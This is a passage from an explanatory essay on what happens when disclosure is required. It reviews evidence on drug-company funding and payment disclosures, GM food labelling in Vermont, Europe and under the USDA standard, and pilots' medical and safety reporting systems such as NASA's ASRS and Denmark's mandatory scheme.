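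MDedge reports that doctors were 32 per cent less willing to prescribe a drug when the trial summary disclosed industry funding than when it didn't mention funding, and half as willing as when it named the NIH as the funder. Disclosing industry funding reduced their willingness nearly as much as lowering the trial's rigour from medium to low, which reduced it by 36 per cent. The comparison with summaries that omitted funding matters most for a mandate, because it shows that a company gained a lot by leaving out the funder. The unravelling argument predicts that it would gain nothing, because doctors would assume the worst of a missing statement.

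It is hard to tell how much of this penalty is stigma. Industry-funded trials more often favour the sponsor, even after researchers adjust for study quality. The Incidental Economist lists faults that a reader can't see in a summary, such as withheld data, unpublished failures and ghostwritten papers, and argues that it is rational to discount industry trials if these faults are more common in them. But nobody knows how large the discount should be, and examples of misconduct don't establish how common it is. The doctors discounted rigorous and weak industry trials by similar amounts. That makes sense if they feared hidden faults that good design cannot prevent, but less sense if good design protects against a sponsor's influence.

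Disclosure does not reliably lead to a penalty. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a randomised trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found that disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they judged a trial of a fictitious drug to be, although they were critical of the industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that such disclosures had a large effect on their confidence in a study's conclusions.

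### Peer reviewers who did not react

Those doctors were judging short summaries for an experiment, whereas *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a working journal. Between June 2014 and January 2018, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 1,480 research manuscripts out for review. Authors had already declared their conflicts on a standard form, which the journal's reviewers do not normally see. The researchers sent each manuscript's declaration to some of its reviewers and not to others, so they could compare reviews of the same paper. Reviewers did not know who the authors were.

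The 838 reviewers gave papers an average of 2.70 out of 5 when they did not see the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations and 2.74 when they did. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.85 and 2.96. The margin of error on the difference for these papers runs from a drop of 0.05 points to a gain of 0.26, so any penalty for disclosure was probably very small. When John and colleagues asked the reviewers what score they would have given in the other group, their answers barely differed from their real scores.

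The reviewers called conflicts of interest important and believed that they could correct for them, but nobody had told them how. In an account from Carnegie Mellon University, Leslie John asked whether a reviewer should recommend rejection or scrutinise the methods, and noted that there is no consensus. Readers in experiments with invented summaries often see several in a row with different funders, which makes the funder hard to miss, and doctors know that they are expected to distrust industry. In the one earlier study that showed each reader a single summary, the disclosure had no effect.

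Declaring a conflict did not lower the paper's rating, which is reassuring for honest authors, at least at the review stage, but less so for anyone who relies on reviewers to make up for bias. The reviewers had the information, but it had no measurable effect on their reviews, so a mandate to show them the disclosure form would neither backfire nor help much.

### When payments to every doctor become public

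The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, part of the 2010 health reform law, requires drug and device makers to report their payments and gifts to doctors. The government has published the reports on a website called Open Payments since 30 September 2014. For *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019), Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues surveyed American adults as the data first came out and again two years later, following 1,388 people who kept the same doctor. Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont had published such payments before the federal law, so the researchers could subtract the change in trust there from the change elsewhere.

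Patients' trust in their own doctor fell by 0.56 points relative to those three states, on a 5-to-25 scale where the average had been 20.5. Trust in the medical profession fell by 0.35 points. The fall in trust in their own doctor did not depend on whether patients knew that the doctor had taken money. Earlier surveys found that fewer than 5 per cent of American adults knew about their doctor's payments or had used the website. Most patients therefore probably reacted to news coverage, much of which focused on very large sums paid to a minority of doctors.

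A doctor who had never accepted even a free meal from industry could therefore lose trust along with other doctors. For that doctor the loss is stigma, and refusing payments doesn't prevent it if patients never look up who receives them. The drop in trust is small, under 3 per cent of the scale's range, and only 144 of the respondents lived in the comparison states. Lower trust also isn't always harmful, since patients may have trusted doctors too much before. But Kanter and colleagues cite research suggesting that trust affects whether patients follow treatment and seek preventive care, so even a small loss across a whole country could matter.

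### Dropping the conflict

In the coin and lottery experiments, advisers could not refuse the conflict. Many real advisers can, and for them a penalty may be what makes a mandate work. In their second experiment, Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose between earning $5 if the client guessed accurately and $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high. When the choice would stay secret, 63 per cent took the conflicted deal, compared with 33 per cent when the client would learn of it. The share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14 to 35 per cent with disclosure.

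A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could decide for themselves whether to disclose.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers who took the conflicted deal | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Clients who guessed correctly | 30% | 51% | 52% |
| Average overstatement by advisers who took the deal | 144 dots | 146 dots | 136 dots |

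As the last row shows, advisers who kept the conflict exaggerated as much under a mandate as in secret. Clients did better under the mandate because fewer advisers had a conflict. Most advisers who refused the conflict gave ethical reasons, but money probably influenced them too. When the deal stayed secret, conflicted advisers earned $5.52 on average and the others $2.11. Under a mandate, they earned $4.29 and $2.93, a difference that could be due to chance.

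Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure. Every adviser who refused the conflict chose to disclose having none, and 11 of the 20 who accepted it chose to disclose it. This is close to unravelling, but the researchers had removed two of the usual obstacles. They told clients whenever an adviser declined to disclose, so nobody could overlook the silence, and clients had no reason to doubt an adviser who reported having no conflict.

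### What happened after the sunshine laws

Sah and Loewenstein expect the deterrent effect of disclosure to grow with the size of the payment. A free pen would cause a doctor little embarrassment but is easy to give up, while a paid holiday is more tempting but also more damaging when patients find out. Evidence from American disclosure laws supports this idea better for small payments than for large ones. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises several studies. Chen and colleagues found that in states whose laws required public posting, payments fell among doctors who accepted less than $100 and rose among those who accepted more. Guo and colleagues found that the federal law had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

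One explanation is that a lunch isn't worth any risk to a doctor's reputation, but a large consulting contract may be, especially when so few patients check. Companies may also have preferred to concentrate their money on doctors who didn't mind the publicity. Either way, counting the doctors who stopped taking payments would overstate what the laws achieved.

The pattern looks different among surgeons. *Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* used a 2007 legal settlement under which makers of hip and knee implants already had to publish their payments. After the federal law, surgeons received more general payments, mostly food and drink, but the median payment was smaller. Research funding showed no differential change. According to the study, little payment data exists from before disclosure became compulsory, which makes it hard to measure what these laws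 changed.

According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Guo and Sriram found that the Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and cholesterol-lowering statins, both branded and generic. If companies had only been steering doctors towards expensive brands, generic prescriptions would probably have held steady or risen, so the law may have reduced marketing that encouraged these treatments in general. Whether patients benefited depends on how many of the lost prescriptions they needed, and it is not clear that the drop in statins helped them.

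### Payments that authors leave out

Public payment records also let outsiders check authors' disclosures. Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2012), in *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies*, compared what authors declared in their papers with what seven drug companies had reported paying them. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, had collected the company reports in its Dollars for Docs database. This comparison is a better test for concealment than counting declarations, because the company records show which authors had something to declare.

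Disclosure figures mislead without a record of the conflicts authors actually had. Cain's thesis cites a 2001 survey as showing that authors disclose less than 1 per cent of conflicts in scientific articles. But a low count of published declarations could mean that authors hid many conflicts or that they had few. The 76 papers that disclosed AI help presented the same difficulty.

Even a mismatch with a payment record does not prove concealment. The standard form that John and colleagues describe asks about support for the work and about relevant relationships in the past 36 months. An author may have received a payment before that period or thought it irrelevant to the paper, or the company may have recorded it incorrectly. A mismatch still gives an editor grounds to question the author, which a detector of AI writing usually cannot provide.

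Under the hiding rule from the economic models, a payment record filed by the company raises the chance of exposure. Exposure could be almost certain for someone who omits a payment the company has already published, but only if an editor, reporter or rival checks, and patients rarely do. A journal that compared every submission with the payment database could make it pointless to omit payments listed there, without imposing a larger fine.

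Shifting the duty to disclose from doctors to payers also prevents doctors from escaping the disclosure penalty by keeping quiet. Honest doctors therefore no longer lose out to colleagues who hide payments, although they may still share in the general loss of trust that Kanter and colleagues measured.

The federal law requiring drug companies to report their payments originally covered those made to doctors and teaching hospitals, which left out many scientists who write about drugs. This kind of reporting also requires a second party that knows the fact and has kept a record of it, as a drug company does of its payments. Often nobody but the person responsible knows about a medical error or an essay written with a chatbot, so a regulator that wants to hear about those has to make it safe for that person to speak.

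## Market data on labels for genetically modified food

A food maker who dislikes a label can change the recipe, just as a doctor who dislikes disclosing a payment can stop accepting it. Supermarkets record what people buy before and after a label appears, so researchers have sales data that most studies of disclosure lack. The best evidence concerns genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from crops whose genetic material has been altered with techniques such as recombinant DNA.

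*Direct and Indirect Effects of Mandatory GMO Disclosure* (Adalja, Liaukonytė and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 report by the US National Academies of Sciences for the scientific consensus that no substantiated evidence shows GM foods to be unsafe or less healthy than other foods. If shoppers pay less for labelled food because they fear for their health, the loss is therefore due to stigma. Food-safety research does not settle whether someone should object to how GM crops are farmed.

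### What people say and what they buy

Food makers had good reason to fear a GM label. In 2018, 49 per cent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that GM food was less healthy than other food. Hundreds of studies have used surveys or laboratory experiments to ask people what they would pay for GM and non-GM versions of a food. According to Adalja and colleagues, people in these studies would pay on average over 40 per cent more for the non-GM version. The estimates vary widely, and a 2009 review of 51 studies traced much of the variation to how researchers asked the question.

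Between 2012 and 2017, cereals certified as "non-GMO" (GMO means genetically modified organism) made up 3.9 per cent of the cereal volume sold in seven states with prominent labelling campaigns, and 2.1 per cent elsewhere. They cost about a fifth more per ounce than GM cereals from the three largest makers. This price comparison is rough because the cereals differ in more than their GM content. But if people valued the absence of GM ingredients at 40 per cent, many more of them should have bought certified cereals at a 20 per cent premium.

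People also voted differently from how they answered pollsters. *Biotechnology activism is dead; long live biotechnology activism!* reports that polls between 2013 and 2015 put support for mandatory labels at 89 to 93 per cent, yet voters in Washington, Oregon and Colorado rejected them in 2013 and 2014. Campaigns against the measures may have changed some minds. It is also easy to tell a pollster that more information would be good, just as it is easy to give a lower rating to a fictitious colleague who used AI.

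### Opinion in Vermont

Vermont is the only state that has put its own mandatory GM label into effect. From 1 July 2016, packaged food with more than 0.9 per cent GM ingredients had to carry words such as "produced using genetic engineering", and makers who left them off faced a fine of $1,000 a day per product. Four weeks later President Obama signed a federal law that overrode Vermont's, but the labels stayed on many packages for months.

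Opponents of GM labels had argued that shoppers would read them as a warning. Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, tested this with five surveys of 7,871 people in total, three before the labels appeared and two after. They asked Vermonters by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, and asked people in the rest of the country online how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Both questions used a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most hostile answer.

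| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 | 0.55 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 | 0.44 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 0.85 |
| *Labels appear* | | | |
| November 2016 | 3.47 | 3.36 | 0.11 |
| March 2017 | 3.72 | 3.19 | 0.53 |

Kolodinsky and Lusk conclude that Vermont's label reduced opposition to genetically modified food by 19 per cent. Like the study of patients' trust in their doctors, theirs compares changes over time, so differences in questions and survey methods don't matter as long as their effect stayed constant. The average gap between Vermont and the rest of the country narrowed by 0.28 points after the labels appeared, which is about 7 per cent of the score Vermont would otherwise have had. The 19 per cent figure comes from a model that gives each place its own trend over time. Opposition in Vermont was rising before the labels appeared,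 so this model probably projects a further rise, and the difference between that projection and actual opposition is counted as the label's effect.

Even the smaller figure looks fragile when the surveys are compared one by one. By March 2017 the gap was almost exactly what it had been three years earlier. Most of the apparent fall comes from comparing a March 2016 survey that found very strong opposition with a November survey that found very mild opposition. That March, the US Senate was debating a bill to replace state labels with a voluntary national one, and the debate may have stirred up feeling in Vermont. Alternatively, the label may have calmed people and the effect may have faded as the labelled packages sold out. Either way, opposition was no higher after the labels than before, which counts against the prediction that a plain label would alarm people.

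Researchers can only guess why a label might reassure people. Earlier research suggests that labels give people a sense of control. Lusk suggested to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that people who see the label on a brand they already trust may decide the ingredients must be acceptable.

An attitude survey can't show whether any of this affected sales. A Vermonter might have stopped opposing GM food and still bought the cereal without the label, or kept opposing it and bought their usual cereal despite the label. Kolodinsky and Lusk also did not record which respondents had seen a label.

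### Sales of breakfast cereal

Adalja and colleagues studied purchases instead in *GMO and Non-GMO Labeling Effects* (Marketing Science, 2023), and the 2021 working paper gives the details. They matched monthly sales of breakfast cereal in about 10,000 American grocery stores from 2012 to 2017 to the records of the Non-GMO Project, a non-profit that has certified foods since 2010. The records list which cereals carried a voluntary non-GMO seal and when.

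Adalja and colleagues first looked at publicity. They measured public interest by how often people in each state searched Google for "GMO", and found that searches peaked around votes and court rulings. Fifty-five newly certified non-GMO cereals reached stores during the period, some of them in states that were then debating a labelling law. These cereals sold better where and when people were searching more. Local interest accounted for about a third of a new product's market share on average, and 54 per cent at the peaks. The seventeen cereals that arrived during a peak took an average of 0.65 per cent of the market each, and would have taken 0.46 per cent without the extra publicity.

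Search data can also reflect tastes people already had, as Adalja and colleagues acknowledge. So they compared Vermont with a weighted mixture of Maine counties whose residents had previously bought similar cereals. Maine passed a labelling law at nearly the same time, but it would take effect only if other states followed, which few people expected. After Vermont's House passed its bill in May 2013, three years before any label was mandatory, sales of non-GMO cereal rose faster in Vermont than in the Maine counties.

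When mandatory labels arrived in Vermont, Adalja and colleagues found no statistically detectable change in demand there for either GM or non-GM cereal. They infer that shoppers who wanted to avoid GM ingredients were already looking for the voluntary seal. Liaukonytė told Chicago Booth that people who care had already made their choices, and that the GMO label still confuses shoppers. *GMO Food Labels Do Not Affect College Student Food Selection*, a smaller study, reports a similar result despite the students' negative attitudes.

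This is the clearest case in which a large penalty predicted from surveys did not appear in the market, but the evidence has three limits. General Mills, Kellogg's and other companies put the label on packages across the country from April 2016, so a comparison of Vermont with its neighbours would miss any effect the label had in both places, although Adalja and colleagues say that few people outside Vermont knew about it. The label was also small, and the companies did not advertise it. Finally, the study covers one kind of food, in a market where the shoppers who cared most could already look for a well-known seal.

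The study also found that GM cereals lost some sales to their rivals during the political debate, when they carried no label, and lost nothing measurable by disclosing. News of drug-company payments similarly lowered patients' trust in doctors generally, including those who had taken no money. If publicity about a practice does the damage, a maker who stays silent is still harmed, and has less to gain from concealment than the surveys suggest.

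Kolodinsky and Lusk write that Vermont had no campaigns to sway opinion, because legislators passed the law without a public vote. But Adalja and colleagues, who interviewed some of the organisers, describe state-sponsored campaigns and grassroots activity while officials were writing the detailed rules. If Adalja and colleagues are right, the end of the campaigning could explain some of the fall in opposition after July 2016.

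### Why labelled food disappeared from European shelves

European sales data would have included few purchases of food labelled as GM. In 2003 the agricultural economists Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère wrote in the magazine Choices that it was virtually impossible to find such food in the shops of the European Union or Japan, both of which required labels. In another article that year, which the Genetic Literacy Project quotes, they added that shoppers in Australia and New Zealand, where labels were also mandatory, had little choice either. Manufacturers had switched to other ingredients, and retailers had kept labelled products off the shelves.

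Carter and Gruère concluded that mandatory labels had failed to give consumers the choice that supporters had promised. The labels also required farmers and processors to keep GM and non-GM crops apart, which costs money, and on the scientific evidence they made nobody safer. Whether this counts as a backfire depends on what shoppers wanted. Those who disliked GM food got shops nearly free of it, but those who would have bought a cheaper GM product lost the option.

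A mandatory label is not enough to drive GM food out of shops. GM food disappeared from shops in several countries that required labels, which suggests the labels played a part. But when Vermont required a plainly worded label, some of the largest American food companies printed it on their national packages and kept the ingredients. Manufacturers had little reason to rebuild their supply chains, because Vermont's law covered a small market and Congress was already trying to override it. A permanent rule for the whole European Union gave them much more reason to do so.

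Public opinion also differed between countries. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* reports that most Americans knew little about the growing use of GM crops, that acceptance of the technology was high, and that over 70 per cent of Oregon's voters rejected a labelling law in 2002. Opinion influences labelling rules as well as shopping. Gruère, Carter and Farzin (2008), in *What labelling policy for consumer choice?*, describe how Canada, whose consumers disagreed about GM food, chose voluntary labels for non-GM products. Countries with mandatory labels may therefore be the ones where GM food would have sold badly anyway, so it is hard to attribute poor sales to the labelling rule.

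Retailers can stop selling a product altogether even if only a few customers mildly dislike it. Suppose a tenth of a supermarket's customers would be annoyed to find GM food there and the rest don't care. If the non-GM version costs only slightly more, the supermarket loses less by dropping the GM version than by annoying a tenth of its customers. If every chain reasons this way, the other nine-tenths never get to show that they would have bought the product. Without a label, neither campaigners nor shoppers could tell which products to complain about. Labeling was probably necessary for the European outcome, but hostile opinion and cautious retailers caused much of it. No study described here separates the effects of the three.

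Sales figures are a limited measure of the disclosure penalty because they cover only products that makers kept selling with a label. The makers who expected the largest penalty are the most likely to have removed GM ingredients instead. The American makers who kept their GM ingredients may have done so because they correctly judged that few customers would leave.

The sesame companies added an ingredient, whereas these companies removed one to avoid a label. In both cases, the mandate affected what makers put in the food more than what shoppers knew about it.

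### The federal label

In July 2016 Congress passed a federal law that displaced Vermont's and gave food makers other ways to avoid attention. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) wrote the detailed rules in its *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018), which became fully mandatory on 1 January 2022. Three features of the standard made the disclosure easy to miss, and retailers and campaign groups challenged all three in court.

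USDA's labelling rule requires packages to use the term "bioengineered". Manufacturers may add "GMO" or "genetically engineered" but can't use either one instead. USDA accepted that these terms were more familiar and promised to teach the public the new one. In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the choice because Congress had used "bioengineered" in the law and defined it narrowly. The definition covers food containing genetic material that scientists modified with recombinant DNA techniques in a way that conventional breeding or nature could not achieve, while "genetically engineered" might also cover newer methods such as gene editing. This is a reasonable legal justification, and it doesn't show that USDA meant to hide anything. But shoppers who don't recognise the term may learn little from it, even though it is accurate.

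The second was the format of the disclosure, which could be a sentence, a symbol or a QR code. Beside the code, the law allowed only the words "Scan here for more food information" or an updated equivalent, along with a telephone number, so nothing the shopper could read mentioned genetic modification. Congress had doubts about this option and ordered a study. USDA concluded from the study that shoppers would not have enough access to the information under ordinary conditions, but it kept the code, saying that it had no power to remove it. It then added a fourth option, an invitation to send a text message "for bioengineered food information", which let shoppers see from the label itself that the disclosure was about bioengineering.

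The third was an exemption for food so highly refined that ordinary tests cannot detect the modified genetic material. Sugar and oil from GM crops can qualify, as can many products made with them. Once a maker's refining process had passed the test, the maker did not have to test later batches. Inklebarger (2026) reports in *Roughly 80% of US food products will be labeled GMO by 2028* that the exemption covered an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of GM products. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, gives crisps and soft drinks as examples.

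There is a reasonable case for this exemption. If refined sugar from a GM beet is chemically the same as any other sugar, buyers learn nothing about the food from a label, and any penalty based on health fears would be pure stigma. But many people who want the label care about how farmers grew the crop, and refining doesn't change that. The Ninth Circuit ruled on the narrower ground that the law covers food that "contains" modified genetic material, and a substance can be present even if a particular test fails to find it. The court still left USDA free to set a minimum amount below which a food needs no label, provided the department justifies the figure.

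The court also held that the trial judge should have struck down the QR and text-message rules. On 3 August 2026 the trial court ordered that both rules and the refined-food exemption will lapse on 1 January 2028, and refused USDA's request to wait until 2029, as Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026) explains. If USDA has no replacement ready by then, makers will have to use words or the symbol, including on refined foods that contain any modified genetic material. USDA planned to propose a new definition of bioengineered food in summer 2026 and new rules on digital labels in spring 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*. By 26 August it had not sent the first draft to the White House budget office for review. The headline forecast that 80 per cent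 of food products will carry a label by 2028 is premature, because a new minimum amount of modified genetic material could exempt many refined foods again.

A QR code, like a vague statement about AI help, lets someone obey the rule with little risk that anyone will react, but it also removes most of the benefit of disclosure. The exemption can also mislead shoppers. Someone who knows that the law requires a "bioengineered" label may assume that a bottle of maize oil without one is free of GM maize, when the label is missing because the oil is exempt. A teacher who trusts a blank AI declaration makes the same mistake, except that in the case of the oil nobody has concealed anything.

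It is less certain whether the wording and format change what people buy. *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand* mentions a study in which how much people would pay depended on which type of disclosure they saw. But since Vermont's plain words had no detectable effect on cereal sales, makers may have gone to some trouble to avoid a small penalty. The change in 2028 should provide a better test than Vermont did, because products that have never carried a notice will have to display one, and researchers can compare their sales before and after.

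### A label on every seller and a claim by some

A mandatory label makes sellers of genetically modified food disclose a fact that is unwelcome to buyers, while the voluntary non-GMO seal lets sellers of unmodified food advertise that fact if they pay to prove it. The Non-GMO Project traces ingredients, checks that suppliers keep modified and unmodified crops apart, and tests samples in a laboratory. Sales of foods with a seal of this kind exceeded $26 billion in 2019, so the expense evidently pays off for many makers.

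Suppose a shop sells ten cereals, eight with GM ingredients and two without, and only one of the two non-GM makers pays for a seal. With a plain mandatory label on the eight, every shopper can tell which cereals contain GM ingredients. With only the seal, a shopper who wants to avoid GM food can identify one non-GM cereal and will probably avoid the other by mistake. The seal is less informative, but shoppers who don't care about the issue never have to think about it, and no maker has to print something that customers may take for a warning.

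The unravelling argument assumes that shoppers are suspicious enough to treat every cereal without a seal as GM. If they were, a mandatory label would add nothing. The null result in Vermont suggests that the shoppers who cared came close to doing this. Others may never have learned that the seal existed or what its absence implied, and a mandate would help them most, if it helps anyone.

Mandatory GM labels and voluntary non-GM seals also produce stigma differently. In the cereal market, GM products from the three largest makers accounted for more than 80 per cent of sales by volume. A mandatory label would therefore appear on most boxes, so it would not single out any one maker, and shoppers who wanted to punish the makers would have few alternatives. A non-GM seal on a few boxes favours the products that carry it and can make shoppers wonder what is wrong with the rest. GM makers can therefore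 lose customers to a rival's claim without disclosing anything. That loss affects all GM makers, whereas a penalty for disclosing affects only those who obey the mandate.

Claims that a food is not genetically modified need their own rules, because makers are tempted to stretch them. Under the federal law, a maker may not call a food "non-GMO" merely because the standard doesn't require a label on it. Without that provision, a company that sweetened its food with refined GM sugar could have used the exemption both to leave off the label and to advertise the food as non-GMO. Organic certification, which involves separate checks, is enough to support the claim.

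The non-GMO seal works for breakfast cereal because outsiders can trace the maize from the field to the box. Writers who did not use AI have no comparable record to show, so their voluntary claims are a poor substitute for a disclosure mandate.

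## Reporting systems that protect the person who reports

Airline pilots have to tell a medical examiner about their illnesses, treatment and medication. The examiner can stop them flying, so honesty can end a pilot's career. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 American pilots, and about 56 per cent admitted avoiding health care in some way, for instance by flying with new symptoms that they thought a doctor should examine. According to Practical Neurology, 26.8 per cent had misrepresented or withheld information, and 7 per cent had not reported a prescription drug.

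Unlike the journals' missing AI statements, these answers are admissions of concealment. The percentages cover all the pilots who answered, including those with nothing to declare, so the rate among pilots with an unwelcome diagnosis is presumably higher. However, Hoffman's team recruited respondents through US Air Force clinics and social media channels that pilots use, and pilots with a grievance against the medical rules may have been more likely to respond.

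*Mental health of airline pilots in France*, an anonymous survey of 1,220 pilots, found that 28.3 per cent did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. If a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer, 54 per cent were willing to report symptoms. The procedure was hypothetical, and nearly half the pilots did not say they would report symptoms under it.

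*Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* links at least 5 per cent of fatal accidents in American general aviation (roughly, civil flying outside the airlines) in 2015 to health problems the pilot had not reported. This does not show that the mandate backfires, because nobody can count the accidents it prevented by grounding unfit pilots. But the mandate can do a kind of harm that an AI declaration cannot, because a pilot who hides depression may also leave it untreated, since seeing a doctor creates something to declare.

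American lawmakers have largely accepted this argument. In September 2026 the Senate passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act and the Aviation Medication Transparency Act, which aim to reduce stigma and clarify which medicines pilots can take (Daleo, 2026, *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation*). Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health issues* (2026) traces the renewed attention to late 2023, when an off-duty Alaska Airlines pilot faced charges of trying to disable a jet's engines in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, had already lengthened its list of approved drugs. Even so, the business aviation association NBAA (2026) reports that a speaker at an industry panel called trust "probably the biggest barrier". Darragh (2026), in *Pilots Hide Things From Their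 AME and Congress Just Admitted Why*, writes that for decades the system taught pilots that honesty could end their careers.

These reforms reduce the penalty for disclosure but can't remove it entirely, because the rule exists to ground people whose conditions make them unsafe to fly. A mistake in the cockpit, by contrast, is over by the time the pilot reports it, so a regulator can forgive it in exchange for hearing about it. Pilots who hide things from their doctors report their mistakes in very large numbers.

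### A neutral operator with no power to punish

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

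The FAA wanted such warnings to reach everyone, but it also fines pilots and suspends their licences. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised this would discourage pilots from reporting their mistakes to it. So it asked the space agency NASA, which also does aviation research, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system opened in April 1976, and its rules appear in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

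Pilots, controllers, mechanics and flight attendants can report a hazard or a mistake, including their own, on a form online or on paper. The form includes an identification strip with the reporter's details. NASA first screens each report for crimes and accidents. It leaves the reporter's name on these reports and sends those about crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and those about accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

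All other reports stay confidential. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each one within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA then returns the date-stamped strip to the reporter as a receipt and keeps no copy. It deletes anything that could identify the people involved, adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

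If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to an organisation that can fix it, but NASA cannot order the fix. After one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, so most reports add to a body of knowledge without leading to a specific repair.

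The FAA has promised not to ask NASA who sent a report, and its regulations bar it from using a report to punish anyone unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. It can still learn about a violation some other way, such as from a controller. It may then record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence.
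- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have become aware of it.

In the economic models, people decide whether to hide something by weighing the disclosure penalty against the chance of exposure and the fine. Here the disclosure penalty is close to zero because nobody who could punish the pilot learns who reported, and a report also cancels the fine if the FAA finds out anyway. A pilot who cares only about keeping a licence should therefore report any honest mistake that someone else may have noticed. The waiver gives no such reason to report a mistake that nobody else could have seen, so the system relies on pilots' goodwill for those reports.

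### What a count of reports can show

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the system's early days and now receives more than 10,000 in a typical month. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million. The growth shows that people in aviation are willing to use the system, but it is very weak evidence about whether flying has become safer.

If pilots make 1,000 mistakes a year and report a tenth of them, they file 100 reports. If better training then cuts the mistakes to 800 while growing trust doubles the reporting rate, the count rises to 160. Someone who looked only at the reports would think flying had become more dangerous. The count also changes with the amount of flying, and the actual number of reports fell by 39 per cent in 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, when the pandemic reduced air travel. Filing online is easier than posting a form, and companies can now forward reports from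 their own systems, so convenience probably explains some of the growth in reports too.

Organisations tend to pick the flattering interpretation of a change in the number of reports. NASA called the surge in reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter operators, recorded fewer reports in 2025. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation takes this as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working, though it promises to watch for "reporting fatigue". Either change can be good news, but a charter company can't tell from the count alone whether it is.

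A second record can help show whether a drop in reports means fewer violations or less reporting. When reports of regulatory violations to the charter programme fell earlier in 2025, the foundation admitted that fewer employees might be taking part. The trade publication AIN (2025) thought this could be the more likely explanation, because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month. A record that doesn't depend on anyone's candour would be an even better check. Drug companies' payment data provided one for disclosures in medical papers, and radar recordings could provide one for aircraft that fly too close together.

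### Denmark makes reporting compulsory

Denmark has tried both exposing and protecting people who report. Pilots there used to file reports voluntarily, with no protection from the press or from prosecution. According to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, the freedom of information act forced the aviation regulator to reveal the reports' contents in 1997, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level. The drop probably came from pilots who stopped reporting once outsiders could read what they wrote, rather than from safer flying. This is a single episode without a comparison group, but it is unusually direct evidence that publicity can deter voluntary reporting.

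In 2001 the Danish parliament made it an offence for staff not to report a safety event and for officials to reveal a reporter's identity. The same law bars the state from prosecuting people on the basis of their own reports. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives early results for pilots, and a 2004 guide by GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, gives them for air traffic controllers.

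| Reports | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers, all events | 15 in a year | 980 in the first year |
| Controllers, aircraft closer together than the rules allow | 15 | 40 to 50 |
| Pilots, operational events | Not given | More than 75% higher |

The rise from 15 to 980 is misleading if quoted alone, because most of the new reports described lesser events that controllers had not been reporting at all. Reports of aircraft too close together, the events that matter most, roughly tripled. If the true number of these events stayed the same, controllers had previously not been reporting about two thirds of them. Pilots' reports rose much less, and part of the increase may be recovery from the earlier collapse. If their reports had halved in line with the total, a rise of 75 per cent would still leave them an eighth below the 1996 level.

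Parliament introduced the duty to report and the protection together, so we cannot tell from the Danish figures how much each contributed to the increase in reports. Without protection, the duty might have produced blank forms, as it has in universities. NASA has succeeded with protection and no duty to report, although it also offers pilots a waiver as an incentive. The Danish increase lasted, with the regulator receiving an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to early 2007, in a country with a little over 6,000 aviation licences.

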